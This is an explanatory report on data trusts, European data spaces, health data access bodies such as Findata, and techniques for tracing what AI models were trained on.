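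Suppose a drug company asks a trust for blood-pressure records to train a model. The trustees must decide whether this fits the trust's purpose, who might gain or lose, which records to release and on what terms, and how to enforce those terms. Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, recommend that trustees bring together a range of people to discuss contentious requests. They also note that many organisations wanted to control exactly how others used their data, which is difficult because nobody can foresee every use and a trust that needs everyone's agreement to each one would be slow. The more members a trust has, and the more their interests differ, the more it has to rely on the trustees' discretion.

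The term also covers two different arrangements. The Open Data Institute's definition allows the members to be companies or public bodies that pool their data, while Delacroix and Lawrence have in mind trusts whose members are individuals. A 2017 review of the British AI industry used "data trust" to mean a standard framework for sharing data between organisations, but Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that such a framework has much in common with a legal trust. Who the members are matters for consent because, if they are hospitals, the trustees owe their loyalty to the hospitals and not to the patients.

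A trust of individuals also has a weak point, because its trustees may be unable to withdraw data from a company that misuses it. Delacroix and Lawrence want people to be able to choose among many trusts and switch between them, which requires that power of withdrawal. But European law gives only a limited right to erasure, and a company with an overriding legitimate interest can keep the data.

### Three pilots in three months

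The British government paid for the first three pilots, which the Open Data Institute ran from December 2018 to the end of March 2019. The institute called them pilots but thought of them as "alphas", early versions that test an idea.

The wildlife pilot was the closest to AI development. The Open Data Institute and WILDLABS Tech Hub, a conservation technology group, considered two ways of sharing data to train recognition software. In one, researchers and charities would pool photographs of animals and animal products so that border officers could identify illegal goods with a phone. Trustees would have had to settle a conflict between academics who collected the pictures for research and developers who wanted to build applications. The other plan was to share camera-trap pictures and sound recordings for software that sends real-time alerts. The immediate opportunity there turned out to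 be cloud companies hosting open data for free, and it was unclear what a trust would add.

In the food waste pilot, the Open Data Institute and WRAP, an organisation that campaigns against waste, worked on sharing data between businesses. Food manufacturers and retailers measure waste in different ways, and Britain already had several schemes for sharing the figures. The team concluded that a trust might be useful but could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the costs and risks. One participant thought it might make agreements easier to set up, but added, "Whether it would materially change the outcomes I don't know".

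The Greenwich pilot, run with the London borough and the Greater London Authority, covered city data. According to the Open Data Institute, one plan was to collect more data on coach parking and on spaces for electric vehicles and car clubs. The other was to put sensors in the communal heating system of a council-owned housing block. The heating data could have shown how tenants used energy at home, so the people it described had more at stake than in the other pilots. The charity Involve designed a general decision-making process for such a trust. Involve's evidence on public opinion came from one small workshop, according to its *Report on Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*.

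By the end of the three months, none of the pilots had settled its purpose and values, and Bunting and Lansdell recommended more work on all three. They also warned that every pilot had, to some extent, risked developing the technology before deciding what the trust was for. The institute's chief executive called for funding to develop pilots such as the wildlife one further, and WILDLABS was looking for money to set up a trust. None of the three appears to have become a working trust.

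The institute itself was more optimistic. It reported "huge demand" for data trusts around the world and found that they give individuals and small organisations more say with large organisations than they would otherwise have. That may well be true of a well-designed trust, but no trust had yet made a decision that anyone could check.

The institute also commissioned London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts*, published in April 2019. The consultants examined the market failures and frictions that discourage organisations from sharing data, and how trusts might reduce them. They based the case for government support on productivity and the development of AI. Because no trust was operating, they could assess the economic reasoning but not the results.

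### What happened after 2019

Two years later, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) reported on a survey conducted for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The survey covered 45 people who ran data trusts or similar projects or worked on related topics. Of the projects, 80 percent were less than five years old or not yet operating. Most delivered four or five of the six functions that the partnership expects of a data trust, such as setting terms of use and guarding against misuse. The trustees' role, which distinguishes a trust from other ways of sharing data, was the hardest part to put into practice. This finding came from work co-led by Lawrence, a supporter of data trusts.

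Lawrence and Delacroix also helped lead the Data Trusts Initiative, which backed three later pilots: one for general-practice records, one for a Scottish study following children from birth, and one for the town of Brixham in Devon. These pilots were closer to Lawrence and Delacroix's own model of a data trust than the 2019 pilots were. None appears to have supplied data for training a general-purpose AI model.

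Some of the better-known successes in this field are not trusts. The *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries* gives two examples from health: MIDATA, a Swiss co-operative whose members own it and decide how it uses their data, and Findata, a Finnish body with a legal mandate from the state. MIDATA has clear authority from its members and Findata has it from the law, whereas the 2019 pilots never had a clear source of authority.

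### The Choral Data Trust

In 2024 the Serpentine, a public art gallery in London, tried collective control over data for training generative AI. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for the project and recorded 15 community choirs around the United Kingdom singing it. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, totalling about 240 gigabytes. The artists then worked with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers from Stability AI to train models for an exhibition, *The Call*, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025.

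*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) is the project team's own account of how it consulted the singers. The gallery formed a "trusted data intermediary" from its curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, who was the choirs' main contact. She held online meetings to explain how the team would train a model and to find out where the singers wanted more information or control. A survey followed. The paper reports over 100 responses from each choir, but that would be more than 1,500 people in a project with "hundreds" of singers, so the figure is probably the total for all the choirs.

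Only 4 percent of the choir singers surveyed were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing for the exhibition, but more than 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training models on it. Ding and colleagues infer that a simple opt-in or opt-out choice misses much of what people care about, since consent depends on who will use the data and why. The results support this inference, but these singers had met the artists and agreed to take part, so a random sample of the public might be warier. The singers also thought of themselves as groups, with over 92 percent interested in credit for their choir and 34 percent in credit for themselves.

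The team then used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements, to ask about licence terms. Only 37 people took part, casting more than 700 votes. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. Even so, 90 percent of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who comply with the licence. About 80 percent were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms.

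Lawyers turned these preferences into contracts. Each singer's agreement with the gallery's company pools their rights as performers and sets terms for later use. Soloists, whose voices could identify them, can also authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. That authorisation is close to what Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, and Delacroix's research centre advised the project. But the company belongs to the gallery that commissioned the exhibition, so it could hardly meet their test of undivided loyalty. The gallery seems to have recognised the difference, since the title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) has "Trust" in quotation marks.

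The singers had very little say over the models, according to Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt or use the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition.

The singers did not make the decisions about the dataset, but they had some indirect influence. In January 2025 Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) issued a licence for the dataset that largely follows the poll. It allows non-commercial use for artistic, educational, research and private purposes. Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must let others use and adapt it non-commercially, and must require them to share their versions on the same terms. Developers must apply to the gallery for any other use, and the gallery can refuse or set conditions. The licence gives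 the singers no vote on these requests.

The licence is also weaker on models than on recordings. When it ends, users must delete every copy of the dataset, but the licence does not require them to delete models trained on it. The artists' first models were ready three months before the licence appeared, so it is unclear whether its terms apply to those models. A singer who changes her mind could perhaps have her recording removed from the dataset, but not from a model already trained on it.

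### A public trust for all training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes something much more ambitious, a national trust that would control access to training data on behalf of the whole public. Its board would represent many parts of society and report to the legislature. The paper argues that AI companies profit from text and images that the public created, while everyone else bears the harms, such as lost jobs and a web full of poor machine-written text. A writer who withholds her work on her own has no bargaining power, because a few pages make no noticeable difference to a model.

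For pretraining, the trust would crawl the web itself, document what it collected, and invite the users of sites that forbid crawling to opt in. For post-training, it would collect the examples and ratings that crowdworkers produce. It might also take in the emails, searches and posts that large technology companies hold, if users chose to transfer them or the government required it. Licences would be aimed at commercial developers, who would pay a share of their revenue, and not at academic research. The money could go into funds for artists and others, much as Canada has passed on a levy on blank cassettes and CDs to musicians.

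A developer could still take the trust's data and secretly add its own, so Chan and colleagues propose three checks. First, the trust would hide digital signatures in the data, each pairing an odd input with a secret response, and test whether the finished model had learned them. Second, the developer would hand over copies of the model saved at different points in training, and the trust would repeat some of the steps between them to see whether its data produced the same changes. Third, the cloud company that runs the model for the public would confirm that it is running the model the trust checked.

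Chan and colleagues say they do not know whether any method of hiding signatures would meet all their requirements, and they acknowledge that repeating parts of the training would be expensive. They also acknowledge that the trust can do little to confirm which model the public is using if a developer runs the model on its own machines and nobody else has a copy.

Under the proposal, a trust that knows which developers hold a person's data could pass a request for erasure to all of them, which no individual can do today. But if the government required the transfer of private messages, people would have no more choice than they have now. Chan and colleagues reply that few users gave meaningful consent to the technology companies in the first place, and that public control is better than private. Public control might be better, but it is very different from Delacroix and Lawrence's idea of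 people choosing a trust and leaving it when they disagree. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge a danger to a model's values, because a government could press the trustees to keep politically inconvenient facts out of the training data.

### Would developers accept its terms?

The pilots give little reason to think that goodwill would be enough to run such a trust. Chan and colleagues leave most of its governance for later, but the 2019 pilots got stuck on governance even though they had far fewer interests to reconcile. The choirs had a common subject, their own singing, and a steward they could talk to, yet only 37 people voted on the licence. A national trust would have to represent tens of millions of people who agree on much less.

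Funding would be a problem from the start. The 2019 pilots depended on government grants, and the partnership's survey found that many early projects relied on public or philanthropic funding. Chan and colleagues hope royalties will fund part of the trust's work, which would also make it more independent of the government. But the trust would have to crawl the web and build its checks before developers signed up and royalties arrived.

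Bargaining power is the harder problem. The Serpentine can set terms because it holds recordings that did not exist before the project. A trust that crawled the public web would offer developers material they can collect themselves, and Chan and colleagues consider a ban on crawling infeasible. They suggest a certificate, similar to a Fair Trade label, for companies that use only the trust's data, and they expect some developers to welcome well-documented data with less legal risk. They accept that some regulation will probably be necessary, such as a rule that commercial developers need the trust's permission to train on crawled data. Even then, developers could turn to synthetic data, so Chan and colleagues advise setting up a trust before such data weaken its position.

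A trust would be in a stronger bargaining position with hospital records, factory readings and other data that crawlers cannot reach, because a developer refused access would have few substitutes. Most national pools aim to collect this kind of data. But the hospitals and companies would first have to give up some control to the trustees, and in the 2019 pilots many of the organisations that held data wanted to keep that control.

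## What have sectoral data spaces shown?

A data space suits those that do not want to hand control to trustees, because each organisation keeps its own data. Carmakers already use one to exchange business records such as carbon figures and certificates. The European Union's health data space will let developers train AI models on patient records from 2029. Finland already has a similar system, and in 2024 applicants typically waited almost three months for a decision.

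### From search to delivery

Suppose a carmaker needs to know how much carbon dioxide a supplier emitted making a brake disc. Both companies must first prove who they are. Catena-X, the car industry's data space, gives each member a verified digital identity, according to Catena-X's *Get Involved*. Each company then runs a connector, a program that transfers data between its databases and the other members.

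The supplier's connector keeps a catalogue of the data the supplier is willing to share. When the carmaker searches it, the carmaker's connector presents the company's digital identity and receives the offers open to that company. Each offer includes usage terms that software can read. The supplier might allow only Catena-X members to use the brake disc figures, only for carbon accounting and only for the next twelve months.

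The carmaker's connector then requests the figures on those terms. The supplier's connector checks the carmaker's credentials. If the credentials satisfy the terms, both connectors save a copy of the agreement, and the file goes directly from the supplier to the carmaker. *From data silos to connected value chains*, by Cofinity-X, the company that operates Catena-X, contrasts this design with a central cloud.

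Together, the agreement and the transfer log show who supplied which data to whom, when and on what terms. But the two companies keep most of these records, so an outside auditor would have to ask for them.

Usage terms are easiest to enforce before delivery. A connector can block a company that is not a member, or close a live feed when the twelve months are up. Once the carmaker has copied the file into its own systems, "for carbon accounting only" is only a contractual promise. The supplier's connector cannot detect whether an engineer has also put the file into a training set.

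If the engineer trains a model on the file, the carmaker can delete the file on the agreed date and keep the model, much as the licence for the choir recordings allows. A supplier that objects needs terms for the model as well, such as who may run it and when the carmaker must retire it. Alternatively, the supplier can let the carmaker train only inside an environment the supplier controls.

### Europe's data spaces in late 2026

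Most of the 14 Commission-funded data spaces are not yet in routine use. *Common European data spaces*, on the EU's official data portal, describes many of them as "still evolving", with the focus moving from design and pilots to large-scale deployment. The Data Spaces Support Centre, which advises them with Commission backing, began a second phase in 2026. Tiran (2026), in *Data Space Brief #10*, describes this as a shift from defining data spaces to making them work in practice. The centre also aims to help them become financially viable, which suggests that many still depend on public money.

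Fraunhofer ISST's *Data Spaces Support Centre* lists the areas in which the centre assesses data spaces: governance, business, legal matters, interoperability, control over data, and trust and value creation. The consultancy Capgemini reports that the assessment found strong momentum in business uses, but that governance lagged behind. Many data spaces still had to finish their rulebooks and settle who has authority over what. Capgemini also considers identity management and the automatic enforcement of usage terms relatively immature. Provenance and consent depend most on these two functions.

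Capgemini is a consultancy with a commercial interest in finding that its clients need help, but the state of the technical standards supports its view. *Quality framework for internal data governance for participants in data spaces* (2026), from the European standards body CEN, is still a draft, with publication planned for May 2027.

Gaia-X, a European project that began with plans for shared cloud infrastructure, has had to lower its ambitions and now concentrates on standards. This leaves open whose clouds the data spaces will run on. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Gaia-X produced specifications, certification schemes and pilots, but no working infrastructure that could compete with American cloud companies. Critics blame complicated governance, members with conflicting interests and slow timetables. The newspaper also reports that the Commission is consolidating its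 efforts and wants to advance at least four strategic data spaces in 2026 and 2027, including one for health.

Catena-X is further along and describes itself as "fully operational". TelecomDrive's *T-Systems brings Ford’s suppliers in Catena-X* (May 2026) reported that T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, was connecting around 70 Ford suppliers worldwide. Ford wants carbon figures it can compare and trace along its whole supply chain, partly to meet regulations. Other members use Catena-X to manage certificates, track quality problems and prepare for shortages.

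A link between China and Europe for battery passports was due to start operating in mid-November 2026. These passports are digital records of what a battery contains and where its materials came from. Catena-X says that companies in China must apply to the Cyberspace Administration to send such data abroad, and that the agency can take up to five months and may refuse. The link is supposed to let a company generate one passport that satisfies the rules on both sides.

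Small companies have been harder to attract. In 2025 Catena-X set itself a target of more than 1,000 new suppliers, according to Automotive World. Germany's economy ministry is now paying small and medium-sized firms to join. Catena-X's *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* describes payments of up to €15,000 per firm for joining and exchanging certificates, and up to €15,000 more for a second use. Even if the whole €23 million went to firms, it would cover only about 770 of them at the full €30,000. Catena-X acknowledges that many small firms lack access or the money to invest, and that the network cannot deliver its main benefits without them.

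Companies that sell data-space technology hope it will also supply AI developers with data. Deutsche Telekom's *CES 2026* argues that AI for factories and robots needs "truthful" data from across the supply chain, and that data spaces can provide it while protecting usage rights. The exchanges so far are mostly for reporting and administration. A carbon figure or a certificate would teach a model very little. Quality records are more promising, since readings from failed parts, paired with a mechanic's diagnosis, could train a model to predict faults. Some members may already have trained models on data they received through Catena-X, but a connector's log would not record this.

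### The European Health Data Space

Unlike members of Catena-X, hospitals and other data holders in the European Health Data Space will not be free to withhold data. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires them to supply data when a national "health data access body" requests it on behalf of an approved user. Only individuals and the smallest businesses are exempt, and member states can choose to include them. The law covers health records, insurance claims, genetic data, clinical trials, disease registers and data from wellness apps. It also covers trade secrets, but the access body must turn down a request if it cannot protect them adequately.

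Suppose a company wants to train a model that predicts which patients will react badly to a blood-pressure drug. It finds suitable datasets in a public catalogue and applies for a data permit. The law permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms as part of scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, so this model would probably qualify. The developer of a general chatbot would have more trouble, because the access body must also find that the data are necessary and proportionate for the stated purpose. The law forbids using the data to advertise, to set insurance premiums, or to make decisions that harm the people the data describe.

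In its application, the company must name everyone who will work with the data, explain the expected benefit, and describe any datasets of its own it wants to bring in. The access body provides anonymised data if that is good enough for the purpose. Otherwise it provides data with codes in place of names, and either keeps the key to the codes or leaves it with a trusted third party.

The company then trains its model in a secure data environment, where the operator logs who enters and what they do. The access body reviews each download so that only non-personal data leave. A company that takes personal data out can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

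This check is harder to apply to a model than to a table of statistics, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. A reviewer would have to judge whether the weights could reveal a patient's record. The law's article on secure environments does not mention trained models. The Commission's detailed technical requirements for these environments are due by March 2027.

The access body has three months to decide on an application, the hospital then has three months to deliver the data, and the access body has two more months to make the data available. A company could therefore wait eight months to start training. The access body can extend each three-month limit by three months, which would bring the total to 14 months.

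In return, the company's model would have an unusually good provenance record. The access body must publish every application, each permit or refusal within 30 working days, and who received which datasets and for what purpose. Datasets collected with public money need a quality label covering their source, completeness and, where applicable, how well they represent the population. The operator must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry, but the user can ask the access body to keep the formula for assembling the dataset. An auditor could then, in principle, rebuild the training set years later.

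An auditor would learn far more from this record than from a Chinese exchange's log, which ends with the sale. But the record covers only what happened inside the environment, so the access body may never know if the company later trains the model further on other data.

Patients have no vote on individual projects, but they can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. The opt-out applies only to permits that the access body approves afterwards. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once for up to ten more. If a patient opts out the day after the company gets its permit, the company could keep using her record for a decade. The opt-out also has no effect if nobody can identify her record in a dataset, and a hospital that no longer needs to identify her does not have to keep her details just so that she can opt out.

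A member state can also pass a law that overrides the opt-out for some applicants. The applicant must be a public health body, or another organisation that carries out public health tasks or works for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics, or research "for important reasons of public interest", and must have no other timely and effective way to get the data. A company could not use this exception to develop its own product, but it might be able to use it to build a model commissioned by a health ministry. Member states may also add stricter safeguards for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps. A patient's control over her data will therefore depend partly on where she lives.

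The law has been in force since March 2025, but its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, so nobody has yet trained a model under them. The rules will extend to data from genetic tests, clinical trials and research cohorts in March 2031, and countries outside the EU can join the network from March 2035.

*The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance and monitoring* describes a pilot project that tested the process in several countries. Approval and access took between one and 12 months, depending on the database. Croatian researchers reused an existing template, applied to a single board and had approval in under six months. In France, two committees reviewed the request one after the other, which caused long delays and weeks of extra work. The Finnish team already had the datasets it needed from earlier work on COVID-19, but had to apply for a new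 permit to reuse them.

### Findata, the Finnish precedent

Findata is the closest working example of a health data access body. Finland set it up under a 2019 law to give researchers a single place to apply for data from several registers or from private clinics. Public hospitals can still grant permits for their own data. According to Suomi.fi, the government's service site, Findata releases coded personal data for scientific research, statistics, planning and reporting by public authorities, and teaching material. This list is narrower than the European one, and a company that wanted to train a model on the data would have to present the work as research.

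Findata granted 375 permits involving hospital data between 2020 and 2023 (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024, *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*). The yearly number fell from 141 to 99 in 2023, perhaps because Findata had cleared an early backlog. In 2024 it received 316 applications and granted 114 new permits, according to a summary by Quantify (2025), a research company that obtained five of them. The median decision took 82 days and the fastest ten. Findata also approved 183 changes to permits, so many projects evidently outgrow their original plans. About a third of applications come from the private sector, according to ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare*, which is favourable to the system.

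The 82 days cover only the decision. Staff then have to extract the data, combine them and replace the names with codes, and Findata charges by the hour for its part. A memo from Finland's health ministry, Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö (2024), lists the 2025 fees as €147 an hour, plus €300 to €2,000 for a standard permit within Europe or €3,000 for applicants from elsewhere. Researchers without commercial funding pay half price for all but the smallest permits. If a large project needed 100 hours of preparation, a European company would pay €16,700, not including the registers' own charges and the rent of a secure environment. The ministry's draft for 2026, under its Swedish name Social- och hälsovårdsministeriet (2025), raised the hourly rate to €151.

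These sums are small for an AI company but large for a doctor doing research without a grant. Findata earns about €1.04 million a year but spends about €3.74 million, so taxpayers pay for most of the service.

Brück and colleagues, most of them hospital researchers, blame the 2019 law for a sharp fall in research. They collected permit numbers from the university hospitals and extended the pre-law trend to 2023. At the four hospitals with long enough records, the trend predicted about 587 new permits. The hospitals granted 234, and Findata's permits added the equivalent of about 78, which left a shortfall of 46.9 percent. Other kinds of medical research did not decline at the same time.

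That estimate is probably too high. It counts each Findata permit once, although the average permit covered more than two university hospitals. In their chart of yearly totals, Brück and colleagues multiply Findata's permits by the number of hospitals covered to make the figures comparable. The same adjustment would reduce the shortfall to roughly 30 percent. The paper acknowledges that researchers may also have applied for fewer but larger permits to save paperwork.

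Even so, a decline of 30 percent would be serious, and other evidence suggests that the law made research harder. In a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, 79 percent found the permit process more complex than before, 64 percent reported higher costs, and 42 percent had not started a study because of such problems. The government has accepted that the law needs to change. According to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a proposed reform would let applicants choose between Findata and the public bodies that hold the data, which could shorten the wait.

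The Finnish system leaves a clear record of who authorised the use of data and when. *Electrothermal bipolar vessel sealing devices*, a study of surgery for vulvar cancer, gives the reference numbers and approval dates of two Findata permits. The researchers did not ask patients for consent, because Finnish law did not require it. They worked on coded data in a secure environment, and Findata ensured that the published results were anonymous. The first permit has a reference number from 2022 and an approval date in May 2023, so the researchers probably waited at least four and a half months for it. Readers of the study cannot obtain the data to check its results.

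The study did not involve training an AI model. If it had, an auditor could use the same details to see which permits the training relied on, which is more than most developers disclose about a web crawl. The details would not show which patients' records most influenced the model.

### Is this fast enough for training?

Leaving data with many holders has advantages. A hospital knows what its own codes meant in 2012 and which scanner it replaced the year after. A thief who breaks into one hospital's system gets only that hospital's records. When several bodies each decide on access, a government that wants to use the data for something new has to persuade or overrule all of them. Each decision also leaves a record, which helps anyone trying to trace the data later.

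Each holder or country may release different data, which is a disadvantage for developers. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* describes how French authorities reduced the number of patients in a dataset, while Norwegian authorities focused on how detailed the variables were. A model using both sources could be trained on too few French patients and too little detail about the Norwegian ones. The European rules will allow a single application for several countries, but each access body will still make its own decision.

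Computing power is another limit. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few secure environments are likely to have. Brück and colleagues counted only nine environments that met the Finnish law's requirements, all in Finland. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* advises researchers to identify any need for high-performance computing, because national services are still developing.

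Some measures can reduce these problems. In federated learning, a developer sends a copy of the model to each data holder, trains it there and combines the results. The records never move, but someone still has to approve the work at every site. The European law also lets the Commission host data from several countries in one secure environment if at least two of them ask. The Commission's planned data labs are also meant to help.

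An eight-month wait is inconvenient but tolerable for the developer of a specialised medical model that depends on patient records. The developer of a general-purpose model can crawl the web instead and may release several models in a year, so it has little reason to wait for a permit, especially one that limits it to a single health purpose.

It is less clear that spreading the data causes the delay. Finnish hospitals granted more permits before the 2019 law, when each handled its own. Brück and colleagues attribute the decline to the new documents, fees and processing rules. Findata also combines data before releasing them, and a central store with the same safeguards might be just as slow.

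## Could anyone trace what a model trained on pooled data has learned from?

People with access to a well-run pool could find out which datasets a developer took, and which versions. They would find it much harder to show which documents led the model to a particular answer. People without access could check less than they can with an open web corpus, where anyone can download and search text copied from public websites.

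### How well developers document their data now

Most developers publish very little about their training data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found in December 2025 that the make-up of training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) blames copyright lawsuits for part of this, because a company that lists its sources makes itself easier to sue. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) had already identified the same incentive in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, and suggested legal protection for companies that disclose. They found documentation especially poor for "datasets-of-datasets", which bundle hundreds of smaller collections and often lose the record of where each came from.

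*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited the licensing of models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and of software on GitHub that uses them. It started with 152,246 models and could link only 39,942 of them, about a quarter, to a named dataset. Many datasets have "permissive" licences, which allow almost any use as long as people who pass the work on include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the datasets with these licences, 96.5 percent lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3 percent had both the text and the notice. Among models trained on datasets that had both, only 28 percent kept the dataset's notice.

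A missing licence file leaves the next user without proof of permission, even if someone knows where the data came from, and these gaps accumulate as people reuse each other's work. The problem seems to be mostly habit, since 74 percent of the GitHub applications in the same audit had both documents. A pool could refuse uploads without them.

Poor records of training data can be expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses two court cases that depended on how a company got or used its data. A US judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books but did not allow it to keep a library of pirated copies, and the company settled with authors for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. In London, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI, which concerned training, because it could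 not show that the training had happened in Britain. A developer that got its data from a pool would at least have a contract or a permit to show a court.

### One leaflet, from hospital to model

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the minimum a developer should record about the text used to train a model: the source of each part of the corpus, how the developer collected it, the licence and any restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the versions that entered training. The developer should also log who approved the training run and any exceptions for particular sources.

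Tracing a document requires a detailed record. For a hospital leaflet given to patients starting a blood-pressure drug, the record includes the hospital's name, the date, the revision number and the terms of use, which in this case allow reuse for education but not for sale.

The hospital has only a paper copy, so a contractor scans it and software turns the scan into text. The software misreads "2.5 mg" as "25 mg". If a model later gives the wrong dose, an auditor needs the original scan and the name of the software to tell whether the error came from the hospital, the software or the model.

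The pool then merges the leaflet with text from 300 other hospitals. If the merged file has only one description and one licence, the leaflet's own terms are lost. To avoid this, the pool has to attach an identifier and the terms to each document, as well as to the file.

Deduplication can also obscure where a text came from, though less obviously. If a drug company has copied the leaflet onto its website, the software that removes duplicates may keep the company's copy, and the record will then list the company as the source, with the company's terms. Similarly, if 200 local papers carry an article from a state news agency, the surviving copy may bear the name of one local paper, and an auditor who counts by source will miss the agency. Keeping a list of every place where the software found the text would solve this, and the list would take up far less space than the copies.

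Next, a scoring program determines whether the leaflet is good enough to keep. The record needs to include the program's version, the pass mark and a list of the rejected texts, since an auditor who sees only the surviving text cannot tell whose text was removed. Orr would also want the record to give the reasons for such choices. He argues that developers tend to write their documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as a tidy sequence. His example is web crawlers, whose operators do not disclose how they decide which pages to collect first, although research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language institutions.

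For post-training, a nurse writes ten questions and example answers based on the leaflet. Her employer instructs her to always recommend seeing a doctor. The answers therefore draw on the leaflet, the nurse's own knowledge and the employer's instructions. If the employer delivers only the finished answers, the pool cannot record her knowledge or the instructions as sources.

A developer might also have another model rewrite the leaflet in 20 styles. The record can include that model's name, the prompt and the leaflet, but it will not show which details the model added from its own training.

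Finally, the developer takes the March version of the pool, uses half of the news text and trains the model on the medical text four times. Without a record of these choices, an auditor would know what data was available but not which data the model was trained on or how many times.

### Small gaps and small samples

Even good records can leave large gaps after merging. If an answer draws on one item from each of ten sources, and each source has sound records for 95 percent of its items, the chance that all ten records are sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With 20 sources, it is 36 percent. For the chance with ten sources to reach 95 percent, each source would need sound records for 99.5 percent of its items.

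This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent. If a single fault spoiled all ten records, the chance of a complete trail could be as high as 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone can identify the ten items, which is usually the harder problem.

Checking what a corpus contains is much easier, because an auditor can read a random sample. If 1 percent of the documents are government propaganda, for example, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5 percent. This is true whether the corpus contains a million documents or a trillion. For material that makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the auditor needs to read about 3,000 documents.

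Finding such propaganda takes a much smaller sample than measuring its share of the data. An auditor who finds three examples among 299 documents can conclude only that the true share is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. To measure a share of 1 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would need about 38,000 documents and would probably have to sort them with software. If the software misses half the propaganda, her estimate will be half the true figure unless she corrects for the error.

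The sample also has to reflect the text the model was trained on. If the developer showed the model some sources four times, the auditor should give those sources four times the weight. Longer documents should also count for more, because the model learns from each piece of text in them. The sample has to be random too, which is only possible if the auditor, or someone she trusts, can access every document.

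### Tools for checking the record

A hash is a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed. China's property register does not require one. A developer can also use hashes to commit to a whole corpus without publishing it. Software hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash is left. The developer publishes that final hash before training. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the corpus by supplying about 30 of the intermediate hashes, even if the corpus has a billion documents.

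A signed log protects the history of the corpus in a similar way. Each entry contains the signature of the person responsible and the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change all the later ones. But neither tool prevents false entries. If the pool attributed the leaflet to the drug company before it computed the hashes, the hashes would preserve the mistake. A developer could also commit to one corpus and train on another, or secretly add to it. Repeating parts of the training run, as Chan and colleagues propose for their public trust, would help detect either kind of cheating.

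Other tools start with the model's answer and work back to the training text. The simplest is a search index that finds passages in the corpus matching the answer word for word. A long match is good evidence that the model memorised the passage, but a short one proves little because many documents contain the same phrase and the model may have learned it from any of them. A search also misses ideas that the model has paraphrased.

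Influence methods try to measure the effect of a document more directly. One common version uses copies of the model saved during training and computes

influence of document *d* on answer *y* ≈ Σ η (g_d · g_y).

For each saved copy of the model, g_d is the direction in which training on the document would move the weights, g_y is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and η is the size of the training step. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive, and the document probably contributed to the answer. Calculating this for billions of documents takes an enormous amount of computation, so researchers use approximations. The method also requires the training data and the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. A list of the ten most influential documents would be misleading if a political leaning came from a million documents that each had a tiny effect,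 as it may.

*DebugLM* (2026) proposes training a model to trace its own training data. Any such method needs correct source labels from the start, so it would repeat the errors that merging and deduplication introduce.

Membership tests need only the model, so they appeal to outsiders. They typically measure how well the model predicts a document, since a model tends to predict text it was trained on better than similar text it wasn't. The difference is small for a document that appeared only once in a large model's training data, and a model can also predict standard phrases well in a document it wasn't trained on. False alarms can also outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training set, a test that catches half of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 50 documents correctly and 495 wrongly.

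These tests work better for large collections because weak signals add up. If the average difference between seen and unseen articles is a tenth of the normal variation between articles, a newspaper could detect it fairly reliably with about 1,240 of its published articles and as many that the model cannot have seen. The two groups must otherwise be alike, or the test may pick up a difference in style or subject instead. A hospital might have enough records to use this method, which is impossible for a patient with only one.

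### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule applies to models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, including free and open-source ones. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

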